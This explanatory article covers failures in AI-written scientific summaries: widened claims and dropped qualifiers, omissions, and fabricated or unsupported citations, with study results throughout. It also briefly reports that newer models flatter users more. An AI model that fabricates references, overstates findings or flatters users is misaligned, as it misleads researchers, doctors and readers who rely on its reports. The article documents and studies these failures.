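# Hallucinated and Shallow Content in AI-Written Scientific Summaries

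## What a generated scientific summary is and how it can fail

A generated scientific summary is a text about research that a large language model has written. It can be as short as the sentence above a list of search results or as long as a literature review covering several hundred papers, and it may appear in an article under a scientist's name. Such summaries became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models produce fluent text more reliably than anything else, so most summaries read well, but a reader cannot infer from this that the content is correct or that it includes the important parts of the research.

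A generated summary may contain something false or unsupported, such as a result that no experiment produced or a reference to a paper that does not exist. It may also leave out something essential, such as the group of patients in whom the treatment failed, even if every statement in it is true.

### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or part of a word. To write a summary, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Let X stand for everything the model has as input at the start, meaning the user's request and any documents, and let the summary S consist of the tokens s₁ to s_T. The probability of the whole summary is then

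p(S | X) = p(s₁ | X) × p(s₂ | X, s₁) × … × p(s_T | X, s₁, …, s_T₋₁).

This product has no term for truth. The model learns its probabilities in training, when developers adjust its internal numbers until it assigns high probability to the words that actually follow one another in a huge body of text. True statements are often likely too, which is why the method works as well as it does. But the training text contains errors and fiction, and according to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on factuality, models have no explicit mechanism for distinguishing these from the rest.

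How a summary can fail depends heavily on what text the model is given. When a user asks about a trial without supplying a document, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. It may describe a famous trial accurately but replace an obscure one with a plausible composite of similar trials. When the user supplies the paper, the model can copy details such as the sample size and the exceptions, and the main danger is that it alters or drops them. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents and the model writes from them. The summary can then cover work that appeared after training ended, but it will lack whatever the search missed.

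A model that does well in one of these settings may not do well in another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on each separately. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at writing from a supplied document, with 74.2% accuracy, but thirteenth at answering questions with a search tool. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% of the memory questions right and 73.2% of the search questions. The two sets of questions differ, and the researchers deliberately kept memory questions that other models found hard, so this gap is not a clean measure of what searching adds. The scores are also for 2025 models, which newer ones have since overtaken.

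A deep research agent is an AI system that searches, reads what it finds, and uses that to choose its next search. After many such steps, it writes a long, cited report that looks much like a review article. The agent can make a mistake at any step, and an early misreading can affect later searches.

Most models that people use have also gone through preference training. Developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better, then fit a preference model that scores answers in place of human raters. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This makes answers more helpful on the whole. However, *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that preference models can give too much weight to superficial qualities, including vagueness.

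### False statements and missing ones

To distinguish the failures, suppose that researchers gave 412 adults aged 60 to 75 either a drug or a placebo. After 12 weeks, the drug had lowered systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) by 6 mmHg compared with placebo. It had no effect in people with kidney disease.

If a summary gave the reduction as 9 mmHg, it would contradict the trial report, an error researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. If it mentioned a second trial in Norway with the same result, readers couldn't verify that from the report, and the error would be an extrinsic hallucination. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) makes a related distinction between faithfulness, meaning consistency with a given source, and factuality, meaning truth about the world. A summary of the invented trial might add that high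 blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. That would be factual but, strictly speaking, unfaithful, because it appears nowhere in the report.

The meaning of "hallucination" is not settled. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how it shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that some researchers would reserve the word for departures from the evidence the model was supposed to use. A broader definition is more useful for scientific summaries, since readers care whether a claim is true as well as whether it matches the source. Hallucination here means content that a model states as fact and that is false or has no support in any source. The Norwegian trial fits this definition, but the remark about stroke does not.

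The other family of failures is omissions, where the summary lacks something the reader needed, such as a condition, a limitation or a rival finding. Any summary leaves out most of its source. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital-stay summaries, therefore counts a sentence in the patient's record as an omission only if it is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and the summary does not cover it. In the study's data, 63.5% of the 2.9 million sentences in the source notes had no counterpart in the summaries that clinicians had written.

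Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 AI-generated summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. In another evaluation they cite, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, 47% of summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. These proportions may not hold for summaries of research papers, because a paper has an abstract and a fixed order of sections, while a patient's chart is a sprawling collection of notes.

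A system that avoids one kind of failure does not necessarily avoid the other. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues recorded separately whether an answer covered the facts human annotators had marked as essential and whether it was free of contradictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage test more often than OpenAI's GPT-5 (67.7% of answers against 59.9%) but the contradiction test less often (58.8% against 64.7%). Fewer than half of either model's answers passed both tests.

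Omissions are also harder to find. A checker can look in the source for support for each claim in a summary, but as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, an omission leaves no text to check. They instead change one fact in the source, such as "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and leave the summary as it was. Then they measure the drop in p(S | X), the probability of the summary given the source. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and change little if the summary omits it.

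On 80 pairs of summaries, one complete and one with a fact removed, this score ranked the incomplete summary as more suspect in roughly 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%, and the best method that looked only for the fact in the summary reached 64%. When Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for the effect of rewording alone, the score's figures fell to 59% to 62%. The method also requires someone to name the fact in advance, which a reader who has not seen the source cannot do.

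Some checks are deliberately designed to ignore omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for a working language-model judge, a language model prompted to grade text, in this case clinical notes. Under these instructions, information that is in the conversation but missing from the note does not count as an error, so a note could pass even if its most important sentence were missing.

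### Three summaries of the invented trial

Here is a faithful one-sentence summary of the blood-pressure trial: "In a 12-week trial of 412 adults aged 60 to 75, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by 6 mmHg against placebo but had no effect in people with kidney disease." It leaves out the dose and side effects, which a doctor would want, and the margin of error around the 6 mmHg and the number of participants with kidney disease, which a statistician would want. If only 20 participants had kidney disease, "no effect" might mean only that the group was too small to reveal one. The summary is still faithful because what it says is accurate and it includes the limits that most affect how the finding can be used.

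The widened version reads: "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults." It omits the size of the effect, the comparison with placebo, the 12-week period, the number of participants, the upper age limit and the exception for kidney disease. It also changes the past tense to the present, which turns one trial's result into a general fact about the drug. The sentence is a generic claim (an unquantified statement about a whole category) and an overgeneralisation (a claim broader than the study supports). It covers an 82-year-old, although the trial provides no evidence about people of that age. It also covers a 68-year-old with kidney disease, for whom the trial's result was the opposite of what the sentence suggests.

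The two kinds of failure overlap in this sentence. Nothing in it is made up, and a lenient checker would probably accept it, since the drug did lower blood pressure in a group of older adults. But leaving out the exception changes what a reader will believe about people with kidney disease. Omitting words that limit a claim can therefore mislead readers in the same way as a false statement.

The empty version, "The drug shows promise for cardiovascular health," also leaves out the outcome. A reader cannot tell that the trial concerned blood pressure, whether it rose or fell, or even that there was a trial in people. The same sentence would fit a cholesterol drug or a study in mice, and it is hard to think of a later finding that would prove it wrong. It may also make readers think of heart attacks and strokes, on which the invented trial has no results. The empty sentence is only one word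 shorter than the widened one, so brevity does not explain the loss.

Text is shallow when it lacks the specifics and distinctions a specialist would need, even if its statements are true. A whole review can be shallow and still contain no error that a fact-checker could mark.

### Shallow writing and machine writing

People write this way too. Writers of press releases and grant applications routinely claimed promise for cardiovascular health long before language models existed. Shaib and colleagues studied what readers mean by "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems machine-made. They stress that human writing can strike readers as slop and that not all AI-generated text does. In one of their examples, annotators marked passages in a human journalist's news article as showing signs of slop. One quality they examined is information density, the amount of substantive content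 relative to a text's length, which is a property of the text regardless of who wrote it.

The traces of machine authorship are of a different kind. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for them in 379 words of style, among them "these", "potential" and "delves", that became more frequent in abstracts as chatbots spread. For each word they took the share of papers that contained it between 2018 and 2022 and extended the trend forward, which gave the share p to expect if nobody used a language model. They compared this with the share q that they actually observed. If a fraction β of papers had AI help, and a fraction r of those papers contain the word, then q = (1 − β)p + βr. Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1, and so

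β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts from December 2025, against an expected 33%. This gives a lower bound of 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, on β, the share of papers written with AI assistance. Holzwarth and colleagues pooled many words so that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one of them. This brought r, the share of AI-assisted papers containing a counted word, close to 1, and they treated the bound as an estimate of β itself. These word frequencies don't measure the quality of the content, because a precise paper polished by a chatbot will show the traces, while an empty one that its author wrote unaided will not.

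An estimated 77% of open-access biomedical papers from 2025 in the repository PubMed Central show signs of AI-assisted writing or editing, according to a full-text analysis using the method Holzwarth and colleagues published in August 2026. The estimate is 52% for 2024 and 89% for December 2025. These figures assume that human vocabulary would have kept to its earlier trend, but people may now be picking up chatbots' favourite words or avoiding them. The figures are also high partly because they count any trace anywhere in a paper. Richard She, in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, used a detector that looks for passages a model wrote, and found at least one in only 12.4% of 2025 papers from 13 major journals. In astronomy, Serat (2026) used a method related to the PubMed Central one to reach the conclusion in the title *More than half of recent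 astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, and found that just 0.81% of papers from 2025 disclosed such help. Word counts cannot show what kind of help was used. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, notes that the method behind the PubMed Central estimate cannot distinguish a grammar fix from a ghostwritten discussion section.

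## Summaries of single papers: lost qualifiers and widened claims

Small changes in wording can widen a claim, as they did in the sentence about the blood-pressure drug. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted such changes in 4,900 machine-written summaries of papers from leading journals. Most of the models they tested widened the conclusions, some in more than half of their summaries.

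### Three changes that widen a claim

The most common change is from a quantified result to a generic claim. For example, the invented trial's result in 412 people becomes "Older adults respond to the drug," and readers have to guess whether that means some, most or all older adults.

Changing the past tense to the present can widen a claim even if the numbers stay the same. "The drug lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg" gives the same effect size as "lowered" but implies that the effect will hold in the future and in other patients. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, so the change of tense and the shift to a generic claim often occur together.

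A summary can also turn a description into a recommendation, such as "Doctors should consider the drug for older patients with high blood pressure." The researchers in the example measured whether blood pressure fell. Whether doctors should prescribe the drug also depends on its side effects and the alternatives, and researchers who have not studied these often have good reason not to give advice. This change was rare in the study. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised 200 abstracts after a plain request, only 5 of its summaries turned a description into advice, while 51 introduced a generic claim and 41 moved from past to present tense.

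A summary can drop several conditions in one sentence. According to one abstract, dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood-sugar control in such patients. This summary omits the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo comparison and the null result, and it adds "safe" although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

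### How often models widened conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models 200 abstracts, half from the medical journals *Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *BMJ* and half from broader journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The abstracts accounted for 4,300 of the summaries, and full clinical articles for the other 600. In one prompt the researchers asked for a summary, in another they told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and in a third they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

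Two researchers then coded each text's conclusions as "generalised" if they contained a generic claim, a present-tense generalisation or a recommendation, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who did not know which texts were machine-made, coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95). The researchers compared the summaries with the original texts. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion, so a model with 65 generalised summaries had a net increase of 45. The table gives this increase for each model and prompt, with a dash where the researchers did not use the prompt.

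| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise conclusions, and across the abstracts it nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of generalised conclusions instead fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to experiments in which people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test that explanation.

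Newer models also tended to widen claims more. The best-controlled comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which the researchers ran through a programming interface at the same settings. The increase rose from 31 in the older model to 69 in the newer one. The comparison between OpenAI's models is less reliable because the researchers used the ChatGPT website for the newer ones and could not control the settings. ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent of them, scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo.

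The Claude models performed best, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of them differed significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for this is weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because its increase of 20 (p = 0.064) is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21 (p = 0.047), which the paper counts as significant. Neither p-value meets the corrected threshold of 0.025 in the paper's methods section.

Experts had already summarised the 100 clinical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, which allowed a comparison with human summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Odds are the share with a feature divided by the share without it, so if 20% of human summaries generalised,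 an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the machine share at about 55%. The comparison did not include Claude. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and university press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse.

A weakness of the coding is that it depends on grammar. When DeepSeek summarised an abstract on weight-loss surgery, it kept the patients, the comparison group and both outcomes, but changed "was associated" to "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as an overgeneralisation alongside cases like the dulaglutide sentence, which could mislead a doctor far more. The rates are therefore a better measure of how often models widened the wording than of how often a reader would come away with a seriously wrong belief.

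A summary can also be faithful to a paper's abstract and still overstate the paper, because abstracts can overstate too. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate the strength of each paper's main claim separately in the abstract and in the discussion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the model tended to rate the claim as stronger in the abstract.

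### Settings, prompts and later models

Peters and Chin-Yee advised users to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people cannot follow this advice because ordinary chat websites rarely offer the setting.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the problem either. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the registry records of 200 clinical trials at temperature 0, with instructions not to use any information from outside the record. An annotator scored 51 of the summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and averaged 2.73 on their handling of statistical claims. The scores come from only one annotator.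 Williams also did not test a higher temperature, so the study cannot show how much the setting helps.

Another suggestion was that developers' software silently rewrite users' requests to ask for results in the past tense. That would prevent the shift to the present tense, one of the three changes. It would help less with missing conditions, since "The drug lowered blood pressure in older adults" still leaves out the people with kidney disease.

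Telling a model which details to include in a summary may be more useful than asking it to be accurate. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, used older OpenAI models to write a newsletter about clinical trials and checked 96 summaries against the abstracts. They counted a detail as correct only if the summary included it and got it right. The sample size was correct in 44.8% of summaries when the prompt was "Summarize this abstract", and in 85.4% when the prompt listed the required items and told the model to leave out any the abstract did not report. The comparison groups were correct in 75.8% of summaries with the first prompt and 94.7% with the second. Zorcic and colleagues did not record whether the longer prompt also reduced generic claims, so their result does not contradict the finding about accuracy prompts.

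Developers have since superseded all ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so the advice to choose Claude or an older GPT model is out of date. Their results also don't show how often current models widen the conclusions of a single paper. Researchers are often careless about generalising from the models they test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of studies that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts generalise from particular models to "AI" as a class, which turns a quantified result into a generic claim.

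Evidence on later models is mixed. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generic claims as more credible than either scientists or lay readers did, which may help explain why models write so many of them. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined reports that combine many sources and found that every system they tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, produced some conclusions stronger than the evidence.

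Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026), in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 a narrower task: summarising two parts of an expert consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries. The prompt listed what to cover, such as timelines and the criteria for returning to sport. Three physiotherapists rated the results alongside summaries by three human experts, without knowing which were which, and the ratings did not differly significantly. The study used only two documents, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The source was also mostly recommendations, so it contained few descriptions that the models could turn into advice.

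### Restating a paper and explaining it

A summary can report a result correctly and still leave readers unsure what to make of it. SciPak, the press team of the journal *Science*, writes 250- to 350-word briefs that tell reporters about new papers. Starting in December 2023, the team spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write them. Abigail Eisenstadt, the writer who led the test, described it in two interviews, Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI* and The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*.

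The team ran about 64 papers through ChatGPT with three prompts, one modelled on SciPak's template. The writer who had already covered each paper scored ChatGPT's summaries of it from one to five on how compelling they were and whether they could go into the press package. The average scores all fell between two and three. Eisenstadt thought the summaries were usable with heavy editing, but not worth the effort.

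These writers knew which text the AI had written, and they had a professional interest in the outcome. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that this was a deliberate trade-off. Blinding the raters would have made the scores fairer but might have hidden omissions, because someone who had not read the paper would not notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the subjects were mice.

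ChatGPT used "groundbreaking" so often that the team eventually told it to stop, which was the team's only change to the prompts all year. It also repeatedly confused correlation with causation. For example, one paper had found an association between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, which disappeared in adulthood. ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds," an error an editor could have caught only by reading the paper.

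Overall, Eisenstadt concluded that ChatGPT could transcribe research, or restate a paper in simpler words, but not translate it. Translating also requires explaining what a result means and how it fits with other work. ChatGPT did well on reviews and perspective articles, where, she pointed out, a human author has already done the explaining. When the team asked for one summary of two related papers, it discussed only one. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* quotes the team's published conclusion that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak’s standards". However, the prompts were basic and included no sample briefs. Eisenstadt also told Grammar Girl that the test did not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

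A smaller study, *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the opposite about context. It compared entries for an annotated bibliography, a reading list that describes and assesses each item. A professor of public health, a recent master's graduate and three versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4 and 5) each wrote entries on the same 15 papers. Two epidemiologists rated all 75 entries with the writers' names removed.

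The raters found no significant difference in how well people and ChatGPT captured a paper's main points. One rater found that 73% of ChatGPT's entries discussed both the quality of the study and its place in the literature, compared with 27% of the human entries. The other rater's figures were 80% and 10%. But ChatGPT made more errors. The first rater found no errors in 64% of its entries and 83% of the human ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The second found no errors in 36% of ChatGPT's entries and 73% of the human ones.

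An entry got credit for discussing quality and context even if the discussion was wrong. Six of ChatGPT-5's 15 entries warned of "selection bias" where the correct term was publication bias, which arises when some results are more likely than others to be published. ChatGPT-5 also produced an entry about human papillomavirus for a paper on disorders of the jaw joint. The raters were not truly blind to the entries' origin. The stricter one guessed it correctly for 71 of the 75 entries, and the other had prompted ChatGPT-5 himself.

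The choice of papers may explain part of the disagreement with SciPak. Colder Carras and colleagues picked some of the most highly cited papers of the previous decade, and a model's training data will have included many discussions of such papers. SciPak used new papers, about which little had been written. The human standard also differed, because SciPak's writers provide context professionally, while the two annotators worked from a short video and two web pages on how to write an annotation. ChatGPT may have been able to repeat existing context but struggled to supply it for new work, though neither study tested this directly.

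### Does the purpose of a summary excuse the loss?

It is fair to object that many of these "errors" are errors only for some readers. What a reader can do without depends on what the reader wants to know. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, put this into a simple formula. For a summary of length L, let R(L) be how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, C(L) the attention it takes to read, and U(L) how far the reader can act on it at all. The value of the summary is then

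V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L).

As a summary gets shorter, it takes less time to read, while R(L) at first falls only slightly, so the summary's value rises. U(L) stays close to 1 until the length drops below a threshold, L*. Below L*, the summary omits the conditions under which its claims hold, and its value collapses. These curves are a sketch, not based on measurements, but they show that L* depends on the reader. "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" is enough for a researcher sorting through a thousand abstracts for trials of blood-pressure drugs, but not for a doctor whose patient is 68 and has kidney disease.

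Spitale and Germani add that without a machine summary people would often read nothing, and that an overstated summary may be better than that. Peters and Chin-Yee also accept that generic claims can make science easier to follow, but they still treat any widening of a claim as a fault when someone has asked only for a summary. That seems too strict for a case like the weight-loss surgery abstract, where the summary kept the conditions and changed only the tense.

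The objection is a good reason to leave details out, but a poor reason to claim more than the source does. "The drug lowered blood pressure in one 12-week trial" is one word longer than the widened version and would work just as well for the researcher with a thousand abstracts. It also omits the kidney patients, but it does not present the result as generally true, and a doctor can see that it rests on one short trial. The schizophrenia headline is unacceptable whatever the summary is for.

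Research findings also differ from the kinds of text on which models have performed best relative to people. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes can often fill in what is missing from general medical knowledge, but nobody can work out that way that a new drug failed in people with kidney disease. Spitale and Germani treat such conditions as part of the finding, so a summary that omits them may report a different finding.

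They worry most that summaries will be reused for purposes they weren't written for. A researcher may save a one-line summary in a reference manager while screening papers and copy it into a grant proposal a year later, when nothing in it shows that it was only good enough for screening. They suggest linking each claim to the passage that supports it, so that a later reader can find the conditions attached to it. They call this kind of reuse a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked a machine-made summary from the question it answered to the document where it ended up. People have done something similar without machines. In a citation network that Greenberg analysed in 2009, authors restated findings without their conditions until hypotheses were treated as facts, and the distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant applications.

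## References that do not exist or do not support the claim

A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the papers it cites, but only if the references are correct. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, or real papers that do not support the claim.

### Three grades of error

Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph about the example blood-pressure trial and adds references. If it cites a second trial in Norway that nobody ran, that is a fabricated reference, meaning the cited work does not exist. If it cites the actual trial report but gives the wrong year or first author, the reference has wrong details, though a persistent reader will still find the paper. If it gets every detail right but cites the report for the claim that the drug prevents strokes, that is an unsupported citation, because the trial measured only blood pressure. Unsupported citations take the longest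 to detect because the link works and someone has to read the paper.

People make such errors too. Systematic reviews cited in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) found mistakes in about one in four references in medical journal articles. People seem to invent references much less often. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* reports no known case of a person doing so, although Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, point to early citation studies that found references to sources that never existed.

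Researchers disagree on how wrong a reference must be to count as fabricated, so their rates are hard to compare. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Ruetsch-Chelli and colleagues (2024) called a reference hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so a real paper cited with the wrong first author and year would count. Xu and colleagues checked only whether the title matched a known work.

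### How a model assembles a reference

A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. Suppose it begins a reference after a sentence about binge eating disorder. The most likely next tokens are surnames that often appeared near that topic in the training text. The model then adds title words that suit the topic, a journal that publishes such work, and a plausible year. It also adds volume and page numbers in the right format, but these cannot be worked out from the title or surnames, so a model that has not memorised them can only guess. Each part fits the parts before it, but the model never checks that a paper with all these details exists.

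A model usually gets the reference for a famous paper right, because the surname, title and journal appeared together so often in training that the real reference is the most probable continuation. For an obscure paper, no single continuation stands out, and the model may join one paper's author to another's title. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. It fabricated 35 of its 176 citations (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder, the most familiar of the three, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

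GPT-4o also supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of these DOIs led to unrelated articles. A working link is therefore poor evidence that a reference is real.

The preference for familiar names is visible in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined scientific papers for references whose titles matched no known publication. When the authors listed in these references were real people, they had 68.8% more publications than those listed in comparable genuine references. A specialist who skims the list will recognise the names and be less likely to notice the fabrication.

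In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches for papers and can copy the title, authors and journal from a record instead of predicting them. References copied this way are to works that exist, but the model may still add others from memory. OpenScholar, a retrieval system for scientific papers, has matched human experts in citation accuracy. In an older test of six chatbots, *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, Malki and colleagues, 2024), Elicit and SciSpace, two tools built for searching papers, had an error score of 1, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing scored 11. Bing could search the web, so access to a search engine was not enough by itself to prevent errors.

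Retrieval has much less control over the sentence that a reference is meant to support. The model still generates that sentence, and it may state something it learned in training and then cite the closest document it retrieved. It may have retrieved only the abstract, or it may credit a paper with another study's finding that the paper only mentions in its introduction. In the test of six chatbots, the most common fault was a reference with little relevance to the keywords of the question (61.6% of references), while 33.8% had a wrong title. Matching keywords is a looser standard than supporting a claim, so the 61.6% is not a rate of unsupported citations. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations more common than fabricated references, but no audit has yet counted them on the same scale.

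The wording of a request can affect which kind of error a model makes. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Strict citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, and open-ended prompts with more unsupported claims. Presumably, a model that has to supply more references than it remembers invents the rest. However, the sample is small, and the abstract reports only an association.

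### How often models invent references

Early chatbots hallucinated references at high rates. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) gathered six studies in which early versions of ChatGPT fabricated 51% of 732 citations, with rates in individual studies ranging from 17% to 94%. Chelli and colleagues gave three models the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews on shoulder injuries and asked for the papers that met them. By their definition, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6%, and Google's Bard 91.4%.

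Better models still invent references when they work from memory. At EMNLP 2025, Tang, Duan and Cai reported this for even the most advanced models they tested on literature reviews. Xu and colleagues then had 13 models produce 375,440 citations across 40 areas of computer science. The best model invented 14.23% of its citations, and the worst invented 94.93%.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026) tested newer models without web search and found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every checked detail right in 31.8%. The remaining third were presumably refusals or responses that cited real works with wrong details.

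Refusals complicate the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half of the prompts and said it could not supply reliable details for the rest. If its 10.2% fabrication rate is a share of all responses, including refusals, then roughly a fifth of the references it gave were invented. A user is far better off with a refusal than with a fabricated paper. Only two of the 26 models declined a substantial share of prompts.

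Another recent result is much more favourable. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University retested 50 widely cited quirks of language models by running the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") that the newest models almost never invented references. The results may differ partly because the Stanford test includes later models. The test of 26 models also concerned only biomedical papers. The rate of invented references now seems to depend mostly on which model someone uses, whether it can search, and how obscure the topic is.

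### Telling an invented reference from a mistyped one

Authors can delete fabricated references before they publish, so tests of models do not show how many reach print. To find that out, researchers have to check the reference lists of published papers against databases. A reference to a real work may still fail to match because the author mistyped the title, software garbled it while extracting text from a PDF, or the work is a thesis or government report that no database lists.

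CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues built, splits a reference into authors, title and other parts, then searches for the title in a database of computer science papers, in Google Scholar and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the raw text again, in case the first split was wrong, and the search restarts. The program then counts how many single-character changes would turn the printed title into the closest title it found, and converts the count into a similarity score, where 1 means identical. It marks the reference as invalid if the score is 0.9 or below, which is roughly a difference of one or two words in a long title.

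Only 0.4% of references in real papers scored that low, mostly because of typing and scanning errors. That sounds reassuring until one applies it to a large audit. Suppose that researchers check 100 million references and that 1 in 10,000 is invented, which makes 10,000 inventions. Even if the checker catches all of them, it will also flag 0.4% of the genuine references, or about 400,000. The precision of the audit, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, is then

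10,000 / (10,000 + 400,000) ≈ 2.4%.

More than 97 of every 100 flagged references would be real. To raise precision to 91%, the researchers would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 250 real references to about 1 in 100,000.

For this reason, careful audits add filters and human checks. Xu and colleagues applied CiteVerifier to 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 citations, which 16 people reviewed over about a month. They confirmed that 739 of these (29%), in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

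*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, uses a stricter standard. In one batch, 904 references were initially unmatched, and a title search in a second database reduced that number to 239. The auditors counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed and it contained details they could show were false. Incomplete references did not count if the remaining details were right. The requirement for false details matters because a search can fail when the database is missing a real paper, but a missing entry would not explain why a reference gives page numbers where the journal printed a different article.

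### Two audits of 2.5 million papers

Two groups published much larger audits in May 2026. Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers in an index built from two large databases, rather than judging references one by one. This matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54% before a final search in Google Scholar.

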